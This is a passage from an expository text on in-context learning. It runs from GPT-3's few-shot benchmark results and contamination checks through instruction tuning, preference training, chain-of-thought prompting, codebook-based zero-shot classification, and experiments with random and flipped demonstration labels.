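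GPT-3 also did poorly on some reading tests. On RACE, a set of questions from school English exams, it got 46.8% on the high-school part and 58.1% on the middle-school part, where the best fine-tuned systems got 90.0% and 93.1%. Demonstrations added little more than a point to the high-school score and nothing to the middle-school score. On QuAC, a set of dialogues about a text, GPT-3 reached an F1 of 44.3, compared with 74.4 for the best fine-tuned system. An early baseline had also scored 13 points higher than GPT-3.

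Several of these tasks involve comparing two pieces of text or going back over a long passage. Brown and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may do worse on them because it reads from left to right, whereas BERT uses the words on both sides of each position. They did not test this because they had no two-directional model of GPT-3's size.

### Demonstrations and model size

Comparing GPT-3 with the smaller models in the study shows the effect of model size. The table gives scores with no demonstrations and with the full number, which was 64 for TriviaQA, 32 for SuperGLUE and 50 for two-digit addition. The SuperGLUE scores come from the development set, so GPT-3's average is 73.2 here instead of 71.8.

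| Weights | TriviaQA, none | TriviaQA, 64 | SuperGLUE, none | SuperGLUE, 32 | Addition, none | Addition, 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 4.2 | 7.0 | 40.6 | 50.2 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.7 | 32.1 | 49.6 | 60.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| 13 billion | 41.8 | 57.5 | 54.4 | 66.9 | 15.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 64.3 | 71.2 | 58.2 | 73.2 | 76.9 | 100.0 |

Brown and colleagues concluded that the gap between the settings often grows with model size, so larger models seem to make better use of demonstrations. On SuperGLUE, demonstrations raised the smallest model's score by 9.6 points and the largest model's by 15.0. The pattern is even clearer on the symbol-removal puzzle with 100 demonstrations, where the smallest model scored 0.1%, the 13-billion-parameter model 27.3% and GPT-3 67.2%.

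The gain from demonstrations did not always grow with model size. On TriviaQA it rose to 15.7 points at 13 billion weights, then fell to 6.9 at 175 billion, because the largest model could already give most of its correct answers without demonstrations. Adding demonstrations could also lower accuracy. The 13-billion model got 73.0% on two-digit addition with one solved example and only 55.5% with fifty.

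The GPT-3 experiments included no model between 13 billion and 175 billion weights. The larger model was much better at arithmetic, but the results don't show whether the improvement between those sizes was gradual or sudden.

### Checking for test questions in the training text

A high test score is weak evidence of ability if the answers were in the model's training data. Brown and colleagues first tried to prevent this by removing from the training text any run of 13 words that also occurred in a test set, along with the text around it. A bug made the program miss many overlaps in long documents such as books. They found the bug after training, and retraining would have cost too much.

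"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" measured how much overlap between the test and training data had affected GPT-3's scores. The researchers flagged every test item that shared a run of words with any training document. The run was 8 to 13 words long for ordinary datasets and shorter for the word puzzles. They then scored GPT-3 again on only the unflagged items. If memorised answers had inflated a result, this score should be lower than the original.

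A search for benchmark items in GPT-3's training data flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but removing the flagged items hardly changed most scores. The TriviaQA score went from 71.2% to 71.3%. The search flagged over 90% of the items in QuAC and two other reading tests, but a manual check found that the training text contained the passages without the questions or answers.

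A few results did look doubtful. The training text contained, in a different format, 132 of the 273 items in the Winograd test, which asks whom a pronoun refers to. GPT-3 scored 88.6% on the whole test and 86.2% on the items not flagged as overlapping with the training text. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, its score fell from 82.3% to 79.3% when the flagged questions were removed. The score of a model 25 times smaller fell by a similar amount, so the researchers suspected that the flagged questions were easier. They marked both results with an asterisk and left out five language-modelling tests that were almost entirely in the training text.

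"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports a search of GPT-3's training data for the three-digit arithmetic problems used to test the model. Searching for the problems in two written forms turned up 17 of the 2,000 addition problems and 2 of the 2,000 subtraction problems.

Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the unflagged items may be easier or harder than the flagged ones, which could hide an effect of leaked answers. A search for identical runs of words also misses reworded questions. Still, leaked answers seem unlikely to explain results this broad, especially on the invented tasks.

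### Learning a task or recognising it

In the GPT-3 experiments, one model with fixed weights did dozens of different tasks from prompts, sometimes as well as systems trained on thousands of labelled examples for a single task. Demonstrations in the prompt usually raised its scores, and larger models did better in the zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot settings. On most benchmarks, however, the best fine-tuned systems still scored higher.

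The GPT-3 experiments also leave open what the model does with a demonstration. Brown and colleagues suggest that the training text may contain examples just like those in the test, that the model may recognise a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or that it may learn a new skill entirely from the prompt. They expected the answer to differ between tasks. Translation clearly comes from pretraining, while unscrambling words and using invented ones seemed to them the most likely to be learned from the prompt.

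The main argument for real learning in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" is that GPT-3 could hardly do the word puzzles without demonstrations. But a low zero-shot score may only mean that the instruction failed to convey what the answer should look like. GPT-3 may have already been able to recover words from garbled text, which is common on the web, and the demonstrations may have prompted it to use that ability. The jump from 8.3% to 45.4% after one solved example supports this explanation, since one example contains very little information about how to solve the puzzle. However, the score rose further to 67.2% with 100 demonstrations, and identifying the task should not take that many.

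### The same kinds of task on later models

Later models are much better than GPT-3 at arithmetic, even without examples. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and other models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write just the answer, with 100 problems for each length. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers got longer, and at 20 digits most of the models made a noticeable share of mistakes. GPT-3 failed nine times out of ten at five digits, even with 50 solved examples.

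In most of the remaining errors, the model either misaligned the two numbers by a few places or carried wrongly in a column that added up to 9 or 10. These two types of error accounted for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's mistakes and 62.9% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens group digits in threes. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short program for the sum and made far fewer errors.

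Model size matters less for simple arithmetic than it did in 2020. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and no instruction tuning scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple addition and subtraction. The 6.7-billion-parameter model in the GPT-3 study scored 11.9% on two-digit addition with 50 demonstrations. The two test sets differ, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

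Multiplication is still harder than addition. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that all the models tested were excellent at addition, but those that answered without long reasoning were very poor at multiplication and division. Models that reasoned at length did much better, and used 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy falls quickly as numbers get longer, especially in multiplication.

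Results on letter puzzles are mixed. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight (publicly downloadable) models with 2 to 32 billion weights. When asked to count the characters in a word without demonstrations, the models got 97.7% right if the word was a single token and 46.2% if it took six or more. Writing out their reasoning first raised accuracy on the words of six or more tokens to 75%. All the models did poorly at extracting a stretch of text by its position in a long document, where the best result, with four demonstrations, was 6.75%. On *CharBench* (2025), an earlier test of finding and counting letters, models averaged 50.33%, and GPT-4o scored highest at 70.73%.

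Tokens cause much of this trouble. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compared ordinary models with models that read text one byte at a time, which in English means one letter. With 3 billion weights and the same fixed demonstrations, the ordinary model scored 41.1% on deleting letters from words and the byte model scored 100%. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) reuses the symbol removal and word reversal tasks but puts a space between the letters, so that tokens don't interfere with testing whether a model can pick up a rule.

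However, reversing a word may require more than access to its letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) gave two small models three examples of reversed words in the prompt, and also gave one model information about how each token is spelled. Both scored 0% and wrote the word forwards.

GPT-3 did no better than guessing on WiC, which now looks like a partly ambiguous task. In *WiC is Not WSD*, Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues (2026) built 1,185 new sentence pairs, because models may have trained on the original ones. They gave six open models from the Llama 3, DeepSeek and Mistral families the word and the two sentences, and asked them to answer True or False. The models got between 59.1% and 75.1% right. Like GPT-3, these models read from left to right, so reading direction cannot be the whole reason for GPT-3's failure.

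Part of the difficulty is that the prompt doesn't specify how fine a difference in meaning should count. A sports club and a club's governing committee might count as one meaning of "club" or two. When Zhou and colleagues listed the possible meanings in the prompt, the average rose from 67.7% to 71.9%. They also had people review 140 of the models' supposed errors on the new pairs, and the reviewers agreed with the model on 76.

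## How a model does a task from an instruction alone

GPT-3 could do many tasks without demonstrations, using skills it learned in pretraining. Developers have since added more training stages that make models much better at working from instructions, and today's chatbots depend on all these stages.

### Tasks that occur in ordinary text

GPT-2 could write a rough summary after "TL;DR:" because web pages often have one there. But pretraining teaches a model to continue documents, and the text after an instruction in a document is not always a response to it. When OpenAI introduced its InstructGPT models in 2022, it gave an example in which the prompt was a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 continued with more requests of the same kind, beginning with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since a page with one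 such line could well be a list of exercises. Users of these early models therefore wrote prompts that looked like the start of a document in which the answer would come next.

### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning addresses this problem directly by training a model on instructions paired with correct responses. The aim is for the model to also follow instructions for tasks outside the training set. Two papers from 2021 tested whether this works.

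Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, started from a Google language model with 137 billion weights and called the result FLAN. They proceeded as follows:

1. They gathered 62 public datasets and sorted them into 12 types of task, such as translation, sentiment and reading comprehension.
2. For each dataset they wrote ten templates that turned a labelled example into an instruction with its answer. A pair of sentences became a question about whether the second follows from the first, with the permitted answers listed underneath. Some templates reversed the task, for example by asking for a film review with a given sentiment.
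3. They set one whole type of task aside and fine-tuned the model on the others.
4. They tested the model, without demonstrations, on the type they had set aside, and repeated the process with a fresh copy for each type they wanted to test.

Because a whole type of task was removed from the tuning data, the model had to apply what it had learned about instructions in general. Removing a single dataset would have shown little, since a model tuned on one set of film reviews will probably do well on another. Even with the whole type removed, the model could still have seen similar material in pretraining.

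The table shows average scores for three types of task. FLAN received only an instruction, and GPT-3 took the tests with and without demonstrations.

| Type of task left out of FLAN's tuning | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | FLAN, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one text implies another | 42.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 63.7 | 72.6 | 77.4 |
| Answering questions from memory | 49.8 | 55.7 | 56.6 |

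FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. It gained little on tasks that already amount to finishing a sentence, where an instruction adds almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions, the model did much worse on new tasks, so the instructions themselves contributed to the gains. The benefit also depended on model size, since instruction tuning made models with 8 billion weights or fewer worse at unfamiliar tasks.

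That last result did not hold generally. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) got clear gains with T0, a model of 11 billion weights. They had collected about 2,000 prompts with very varied phrasing by asking 36 contributors to write prompts for public datasets in their own words. They held out four types of task from training, including the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets with a sixteenth of its weights. Sanh and colleagues suggested that a model this small could benefit because of the variety of prompts and a different kind of pretraining.

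The varied prompts also made T0 less sensitive to wording. When Sanh and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten phrasings of one yes-or-no task, it scored close to 50%, the same as guessing, on nine of them. Developers now tune almost every chat model on instructions, and models far smaller than T0 follow instructions well, so the comparisons with GPT-3 are mainly of historical interest.

### Training on human preferences

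The datasets used to train FLAN and T0 mostly contain tasks with short answers that are right or wrong. People also want emails, explanations and ideas, for which there is no single correct response to train on. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained on people's judgements instead. Contractors first wrote good responses to a set of prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings as a numerical score. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

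Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included demonstrations. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model cannot have known more facts, so the difference came from how it responded to the request.

A model also learns from preference training how to handle many details that an instruction leaves out, such as an answer's length and tone and when to stop. These defaults reflect the raters' preferences, which may not match a particular user's.

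### Reasoning before answering

Some tasks are hard even with a clear instruction because the answer takes several steps. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) found that ending the prompt with "Let's think step by step" could help. The model wrote out its reasoning, and they then sent the question and the reasoning back with the words "Therefore, the answer is" for the model to complete. This method became known as zero-shot chain of thought. A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer.

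Having the model write out intermediate steps before answering raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on one set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on a harder set. This works because the model predicts each token from all the text so far, including what it has already written. Suppose a customer pays £18 a month for seven months and then gets £30 back. To give the net cost immediately, the model has to produce "96" in a single prediction. If it first writes that 18 × 7 = 126, it only has to subtract 30.

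The phrase made a step-by-step solution the likely continuation, much as "TL;DR:" makes a summary likely, but it taught the model no arithmetic. An irrelevant phrase such as "Abrakadabra!" gave no improvement. Eight demonstrations with their reasoning written out still scored higher, at 93.0% and 48.7%.

Developers then began to train models to reason without the phrase. OpenAI released the first widely used reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek described its training method in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). To train a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave a pretrained model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, and reinforcement learning made responses with correct answers more likely. During training, its responses grew longer and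 its accuracy on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

Asking reasoning models to think step by step has become mostly redundant, and OpenAI advises users of its reasoning models not to do it. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 2*, added such a request to difficult science questions. The scores of two OpenAI reasoning models rose by about three percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell by about as much. Responses took 20 to 80% longer with the request.

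### How a classifier uses the names of its classes

Reasoning helps a model use the information it has. When the firm asks a model to sort messages without giving it examples, most of that information is in the class names.

Aarab (2026), in *BTZSC*, describes one common way to set up such a classifier. The prompt contains the text and a list of options, each with a letter. Each option is a short description of a class, such as "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is positive". The classifier takes the raw score $v_k$ that the model gives to each option's letter as the next token, ignores all other tokens and turns the scores into probabilities:

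$$p(y_k \mid x) = \frac{e^{v_k}}{\sum_j e^{v_j}}$$

If the letters for billing, fault, cancellation and other have scores of 6, 4, 3 and 2, the probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02, and the message goes to billing. The formula only converts scores into probabilities. The scores reflect how people used the word "billing" in the model's training text, so a class name works as a very short definition that the firm did not write.

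Other kinds of model also rely on class names. Embedding models turn the text and each class description into lists of numbers and choose the closest match, as Chang and colleagues did with Wikipedia articles in 2008. Rerankers, which search engines use to order results, score how well the text matches each description. Aarab compared 38 models on 22 English datasets. A reranker with 8 billion weights did best, with an average macro-F1 of 0.72, while the best large language model reached 0.67. The comparison left out language models with more than about 12 billion weights, so it does not show what the strongest ones can do.

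The scores varied far more between datasets than between good models. The best language model scored 0.95 on sorting film reviews into positive and negative, but only 0.18 on party manifestos, which have 56 policy categories. Part of that gap comes from the number of classes. But "positive" also has an obvious meaning in a film review, whereas the project that created the policy categories chose the boundaries between them.

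Aarab gave every model the same descriptions, so the benchmark can't show how much their wording matters. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Label-Centric Knowledge Retrieval for Zero-Shot Text Classification*. They tested a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on Casanueva and colleagues' bank queries, which fall into 77 classes. The model classified 68.8% of the queries correctly when the prompt gave only the class names, and 73.0% when it gave a definition of each class. Accuracy rose to 77.5% when a search step first cut the list to 15 likely classes and added up to five rules for telling similar ones apart. Nearly all of this last gain came from the shorter list, although the rules improved another small model's accuracy by almost six points.

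A much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote those definitions and rules from the class names and a description of the task, without seeing any queries. They contained only what a strong model could infer from that information, not how the bank's own staff sort queries, but they still helped the weak model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.0% when it sorted the queries directly.

A definition has much less influence when it conflicts with the class name. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by moving each definition in a codebook, the document that tells human coders how to classify texts, to a different class name. If the firm's definition of a fault were moved to the name "billing", for example, a model that followed the definitions would label a fault "billing". The table shows how often Mistral-7B, an older open model, followed the moved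 definitions on three collections of political texts.

| Texts | Followed the moved definition | Kept the original class |
|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 10.8% | 55.8% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 12.9% | 20.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3.2% | 30.3% |

The remaining answers matched neither. Llama-3.3-70B, with ten times as many weights, followed the moved definitions more often than the smaller model did on the first two collections, but it too chose the original class more often than the moved one. The test deliberately pairs class names with the wrong definitions, and a person might also hesitate to file a protest march under "strike". Newer models may do better, but a firm that uses a word in an unusual sense would still be safer renaming the class than relying on a definition to override the word's usual meaning.

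### What the instruction leaves out

Brown and colleagues give a request for a table of 200-metre world records as an example of an unclear instruction, because it leaves the format open. A modern chatbot will choose sensible columns, and a user who wants others can add a sentence asking for them. This kind of omission is easy to fix because the user knows what is missing.

Other categories mean whatever an organisation's staff have decided. The Global Terrorism Database, for example, records more than 200,000 attacks since 1970. Its coders assign each attack to one or more of nine types, one of which is "Unknown". In *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?*, Meher (2026) used 2,000 attacks from 2017 onwards to compare models fine-tuned on earlier attacks with language models working from a prompt. The table gives F1 scores for some of the types. The two fine-tuned models, ConfliBERT and Confli-mBERT,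 are small relatives of BERT.

| Type of attack | ConfliBERT, fine-tuned | Confli-mBERT, fine-tuned | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Kidnapping | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Assassination | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Hijacking | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Unknown | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

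Gemini 3 Flash came within 0.01 of the best fine-tuned model on bombings, which reports describe in distinctive words. It had the highest score on hijackings, although the sample contained only eight of them. The prompted models failed almost completely on "Unknown", which makes up about 11% of the attacks in the full test set. A program that labelled every attack "Unknown" would score about 0.2. Three smaller open models that Meher tested also scored below that, between 0.12 and 0.17.

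This category accounts for more than half of the gap between Gemini's overall macro-F1 (0.60) and ConfliBERT's (0.71). Averaged over the other eight types, the gap is about 0.04.

Meher argues that "Unknown" is a leftover category, and a model cannot work out what coders put there without seeing labelled examples. The name helps little, because a report can be vague in many ways and still mention gunmen or an explosion. The fine-tuned models had 6,485 attacks labelled "Unknown" to learn from.

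The paper is inconsistent about how Meher prompted the models. The main text describes a zero-shot prompt, but the prompt in the appendix contains five demonstrations, none of them labeled "Unknown", and this rule: "If the description is vague or unclear, use the 'Unknown' category." If Meher used that prompt, the models failed despite having a one-sentence definition of "Unknown". The rule may be part of the problem, since it may not describe what the coders did.

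### Whether a better definition closes the gap

Meher did not test a fuller definition of "Unknown". The nearest test is in *When F1 Is Not Enough* (Tai and Li, 2026), which used the same reports of violence in Pakistan as Mishra and colleagues. Coders had sorted the reports into twelve types, including "Other". Llama-3.3-70B received the written codebook without demonstrations and performed worst on "Other". It classified only 42% of the reports that coders had labeled "Other" correctly, and assigned 30% to "Assassination".

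Tai and Li read a sample of the errors and found two faults in the codebook. The entry for "Other" defined it mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere and gave almost no positive test for using it. The entry for "Assassination" covered any body found with bullet wounds, although the type was supposed to require a deliberate target. They rewrote the first entry to give two conditions for using "Other", and the second to require evidence that someone had singled out the victim. On 1,045 new reports, the F1 for "Other" rose from 0.43 to 0.54. "Riot" also improved, although its entry had not changed, because fewer riots were now labeled "Other".

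A better definition therefore helped, but the model still got "Other" wrong much of the time. The two datasets differ too much to show whether a similar rewrite would bring "Unknown" close to 0.61. The same changes also raised the "Other" score of a second model, Gemma-4-31B, by about half as much.

The model often disagreed with the coders about government attacks on civilians. When Tai and Li looked at these cases, they found that the coders had put some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses in that class and nearly identical reports in another. They left the entry for the class unchanged, because no definition could reproduce such inconsistent labels.

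People also struggle when they have only the written rules. Tai and Li describe a second codebook, for statements in which European politicians claim credit or assign blame. After several rounds of training, its original coders reached an agreement of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Independent coders who had only the published document reached about 0.43. The original team had probably settled many borderline cases in discussion and not written down the decisions.

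Tai and Li rewrote one rule in this codebook as well, and Llama's macro-F1 rose from 0.65 to 0.68. A further revision, based on Gemma's errors, improved Gemma's score on the class it targeted but lowered Llama's macro-F1 by 0.035. A firm that rewrites its definitions should therefore test them on the model it will use, and test them again when it changes models.

What a model has already learned about a concept also limits how much a definition can change its answers. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, gave nine models messages from social media, games and news sites, and asked whether each was toxic. Definitions, examples and automatic prompt improvements together corrected only 34.8% of the errors the models made with the bare question. The models' most confident errors were the hardest to correct. But the models' answers did shift when the researchers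 supplied the definition from a different dataset, such as a narrow one for hate speech. This is consistent with Mishra and colleagues' result, because a neighbouring definition of toxicity conflicts much less with the word than a definition from an unrelated class does. The models' stated confidence did not fall when the definition was wrong, so it can't be used to detect a mismatch.

Casanova and colleagues also suggest a quick check to run before labeling data. They asked each model to explain what makes content toxic and compared its explanation with a dataset's official definition. Models with closer explanations tended to be more accurate on that dataset, though the correlation was moderate, at 0.41. The firm could ask several models what they would count as a cancellation and see which answer is closest to its own definition.

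Higher scores do not prove that a model applies the definition. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) found that adding explanations and coding rules to the class names raised macro-F1 for political events, but the models did not reliably follow the rules when the researchers altered the codebook. The researcher's definition can also be at fault, as Halterman and Keith (2025) point out in *What is a protest anyway?* If the written definition of a protest omits a kind of event that the researcher means to count, a more accurate model will leave it out more consistently, and the final count will still be wrong.

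A fine-tuned model learns the convention from the labels, so no one has to write it down, but it also learns the coders' habits. When Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned two models and repeated their test with moved definitions, agreement with the original labels rose by 5 to 29 percentage points, but the models became reliably better at following the definitions in only one of six cases. If the firm's staff have been putting complaints about delivery in the class "other" for years, a fine-tuned model will do so too, while a prompted model will do so only if someone notices the habit and adds it to the prompt.

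## What a model takes from the examples in its prompt

The firm can also show the model a habit instead of writing it down. If its staff file complaints about deliveries under "other", the prompt could include this demonstration:

```
Message: My new phone arrived with a cracked screen.
Class: other
```

A model could pick up the format from this demonstration, since a single lower-case word follows "Class:", and a few more demonstrations would show the whole set of answers. It could also work out which familiar task the firm wants, in this case sorting messages by subject rather than, for example, by how angry the customer is. It could also pick up a rule that it could not have known beforehand, because most people would call a cracked screen a fault. A model that used only the format and the familiar task would probably still score better with demonstrations than without them, but it would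 keep filing cracked screens under "fault".

Researchers separate these by changing the labels in the demonstrations and measuring the effect on the answers. The table shows the main kinds of changes for a prompt with two classes, billing and fault.

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label on a billing message | What the model can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | billing | The format, the answers, the familiar task, and the link between message and label |
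| Random | billing or fault, by chance | The format, the answers and the familiar task |
| Flipped | fault, every time | All of it, but the link contradicts the class names |
| Meaningless | foo, every time | The format and the link, with no help from the class names |

### Random labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the labels in the demonstrations have to be correct. They ran six language models, from 774 million weights up to GPT-3's 175 billion, in two ways. In the direct method, the model receives a text and gives each label a probability. In the channel method, the label comes first, and the method picks the label that makes the text most probable. The 26 datasets included sentiment, hate speech and multiple-choice questions, though they tested the two largest models on only six of them. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations.

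Replacing the correct labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple choice. Demonstrations with random labels usually still beat no demonstrations. Labels that were always wrong, tested on nine of the datasets, kept 92 to 100% of the gain from demonstrations in three of four comparisons. The exception was GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10% on classification.

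Other changes to the demonstrations did more damage:

- Replacing the demonstration texts with random sentences from an unrelated source cost 3 to 16 points in most of the setups.
- Replacing the labels with random English words cost 5 to 16 points with the direct method, but at most 2 with the channel method, which never has to produce a label.
- Removing the pairing, so that the prompt listed only texts or only labels, left the scores about as low as with no demonstrations, or lower.

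Min and colleagues concluded that the examples helped mainly by showing the model what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how the two were laid out together. The models had apparently learned in pretraining to link a glowing review with the word "positive", and they relied on that link even when the prompt contradicted it.

This is good evidence about the models and tasks in the study, but it has weaknesses. With the direct method, several of the smaller models were hardly better than guessing on many classification datasets, and bad labels can do little to lower the accuracy of a model that is already guessing. Min and colleagues therefore gave those results less weight. Random labels are also partly correct, since about half will be right when there are two classes. Some losses were much larger than the average, the worst being nearly 14 points for GPT-J on sentences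 from financial news. Finally, the tasks were all established benchmarks, and pretraining had probably prepared the models better for them than for something like the firm's rule about cracked screens.

### Flipped and meaningless labels

A harder test is to make the labels consistently wrong and see whether the model follows them. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested five families of models from OpenAI and Google on seven classification tasks, with 16 demonstrations per class and 100 test questions per task. In the flipped prompts, for example, positive reviews were labeled "negative" and negative reviews "positive". The researchers still scored the test answers against the original labels, so on a two-class task a model that followed the demonstrations would score below 50%, and one that followed them perfectly would score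 0%.

The small models barely changed their answers when the labels were flipped. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with flipped ones, so it followed the flipped labels on 77.5% of the questions, against the ordinary meaning of the words. The original GPT-3 models, including the one with 175 billion weights, fell only to about the level of guessing. This largely resolves the apparent conflict with Min and colleagues, whose biggest model was GPT-3. A separate study, *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023), tested flipped labels on open models from the LLaMA and Falcon families. When a model beat guessing with the normal labels, flipping them usually made it significantly worse.

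Jerry Wei and colleagues then replaced the class names with "foo" and "bar", so a model had to work out from the demonstrations which texts went with which word. Small models lost a lot of accuracy, while large ones lost very little. On RTE, which tests whether one text implies another, Google's PaLM models with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters did no better than guessing, but the version with 540 billion did clearly better. OpenAI's largest Codex model scored above 80% on the same task, but the two smaller Codex models did no better than guessing.

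In their most telling test, each demonstration was a list of 16 whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, labelled according to whether a hidden formula put it above or below a threshold. With 32 demonstrations, the largest Codex model scored about 69%, which is 19 points better than guessing. The smaller models beat guessing by 9 points at most. A score of 69% isn't impressive, but the researchers generated the formulas at random, so they can't have appeared in the model's pretraining data. The model still learned something from the link between inputs and labels in the prompt.

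Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, did better than PaLM when the labels were "foo" and "bar", by 9.6 points at 8 billion weights. But it was less likely to follow examples that flipped the real class names. With flipped labels, PaLM's accuracy against the true labels fell as low as 31%, while none of the Flan-PaLM models went below guessing. Tuning on many tasks in which "positive" means positive presumably strengthens that meaning. Min and colleagues had seen something similar in MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 with further training on many tasks presented as demonstrations, which lost less than a point when the labels were random. Instruction tuning doesn't always have this effect, since text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels even though it belongs to a family that OpenAI had also trained to follow instructions.

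### Recognising a task and learning one

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, gave names to the two abilities that these experiments mix together. Task recognition means identifying a task the model already knows and applying what pretraining taught it. Task learning means picking up a new link between inputs and labels. They wrote the difference down precisely. If a model only recognises tasks, then

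$$p_\theta(y \mid x, \{(x_i, y_i)\}) = p_\theta(y \mid x, \{x_i\}, \{y_i\})$$

On the left side of the equation, the model receives the demonstrations as text-label pairs, and on the right it receives the texts and the labels separately. When the equation holds, it makes no difference which label belonged to which text.

To measure the abilities separately, Pan and colleagues ran three kinds of prompt on 16 classification datasets. The first had correct labels, which let the model use both abilities. The second had random labels, which left only recognition. The third replaced the class names with digits and used a template that did not describe the task, so the model had to depend on the pairs. Because the models already tended to read "0" as negative, the researchers drew a new assignment of digits to classes for every prompt.

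Even GPT-3's smallest version, with 350 million weights, could recognize the task, scoring about 10 points better than guessing after eight randomly labelled demonstrations. Neither bigger models nor longer prompts raised the random-label scores much. When the labels were digits, small models did badly however many demonstrations they had, but large models' scores climbed steeply with more demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, GPT-3 and OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, did as well with digits as with correct labels. LLaMA-65B improved but still did worse with digits. The effect was weaker on harder tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

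The digit test may demonstrate little learning. A model that sorts reviews into 0 and 1 probably learned what makes a review positive during pretraining, and learned from the examples only that 1 stands for positive in this prompt. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the examples to a concept from pretraining could count as an advanced form of recognition. The test with lists of numbers is less open to this objection, because no familiar concept separates the two classes.

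### Recognition as weighing the evidence

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) offers a theory of why training on ordinary text would produce recognition. It starts from the fact that a document tends to stick to one subject and one form. A short biography, for example, goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation. A model that recognizes a biography will predict the next word better, so pretraining favors models that can identify the kind of document. The examples in a prompt can provide the same clue. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gave "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was".

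In Bayesian terms, the model has a prior probability for each task, and the demonstrations raise some of these probabilities and lower others. Its answer is an average over the tasks, as in *In-context learning and Occam's razor* (2024), which writes the account as a sum:

$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_t p(t \mid D)\; p(y \mid t, x)$$

Here $D$ stands for the demonstrations, $x$ for the new input and $t$ for each task that the model might be facing. The factor $p(t \mid D)$ is the probability of a task given the demonstrations, and $p(y \mid t, x)$ is the answer the model would give if it were sure of that task. (Strictly, the new input is also evidence about the task, which this version leaves out.)

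Suppose the firm's prompt has no instruction and labels every message A or B. The task could be to label by topic, with A for billing and B for faults, or by tone, with A for angry and B for calm. Before any demonstrations, the model assigns a probability of 0.7 to topic and 0.3 to tone. Each demonstration is a message that the two tasks would label differently, and its label fits tone. For example, an angry complaint about a crashing app is labelled A. Such a label has a probability of 0.8 under tone and 0.2 under topic, so each demonstration is four times as likely under tone.

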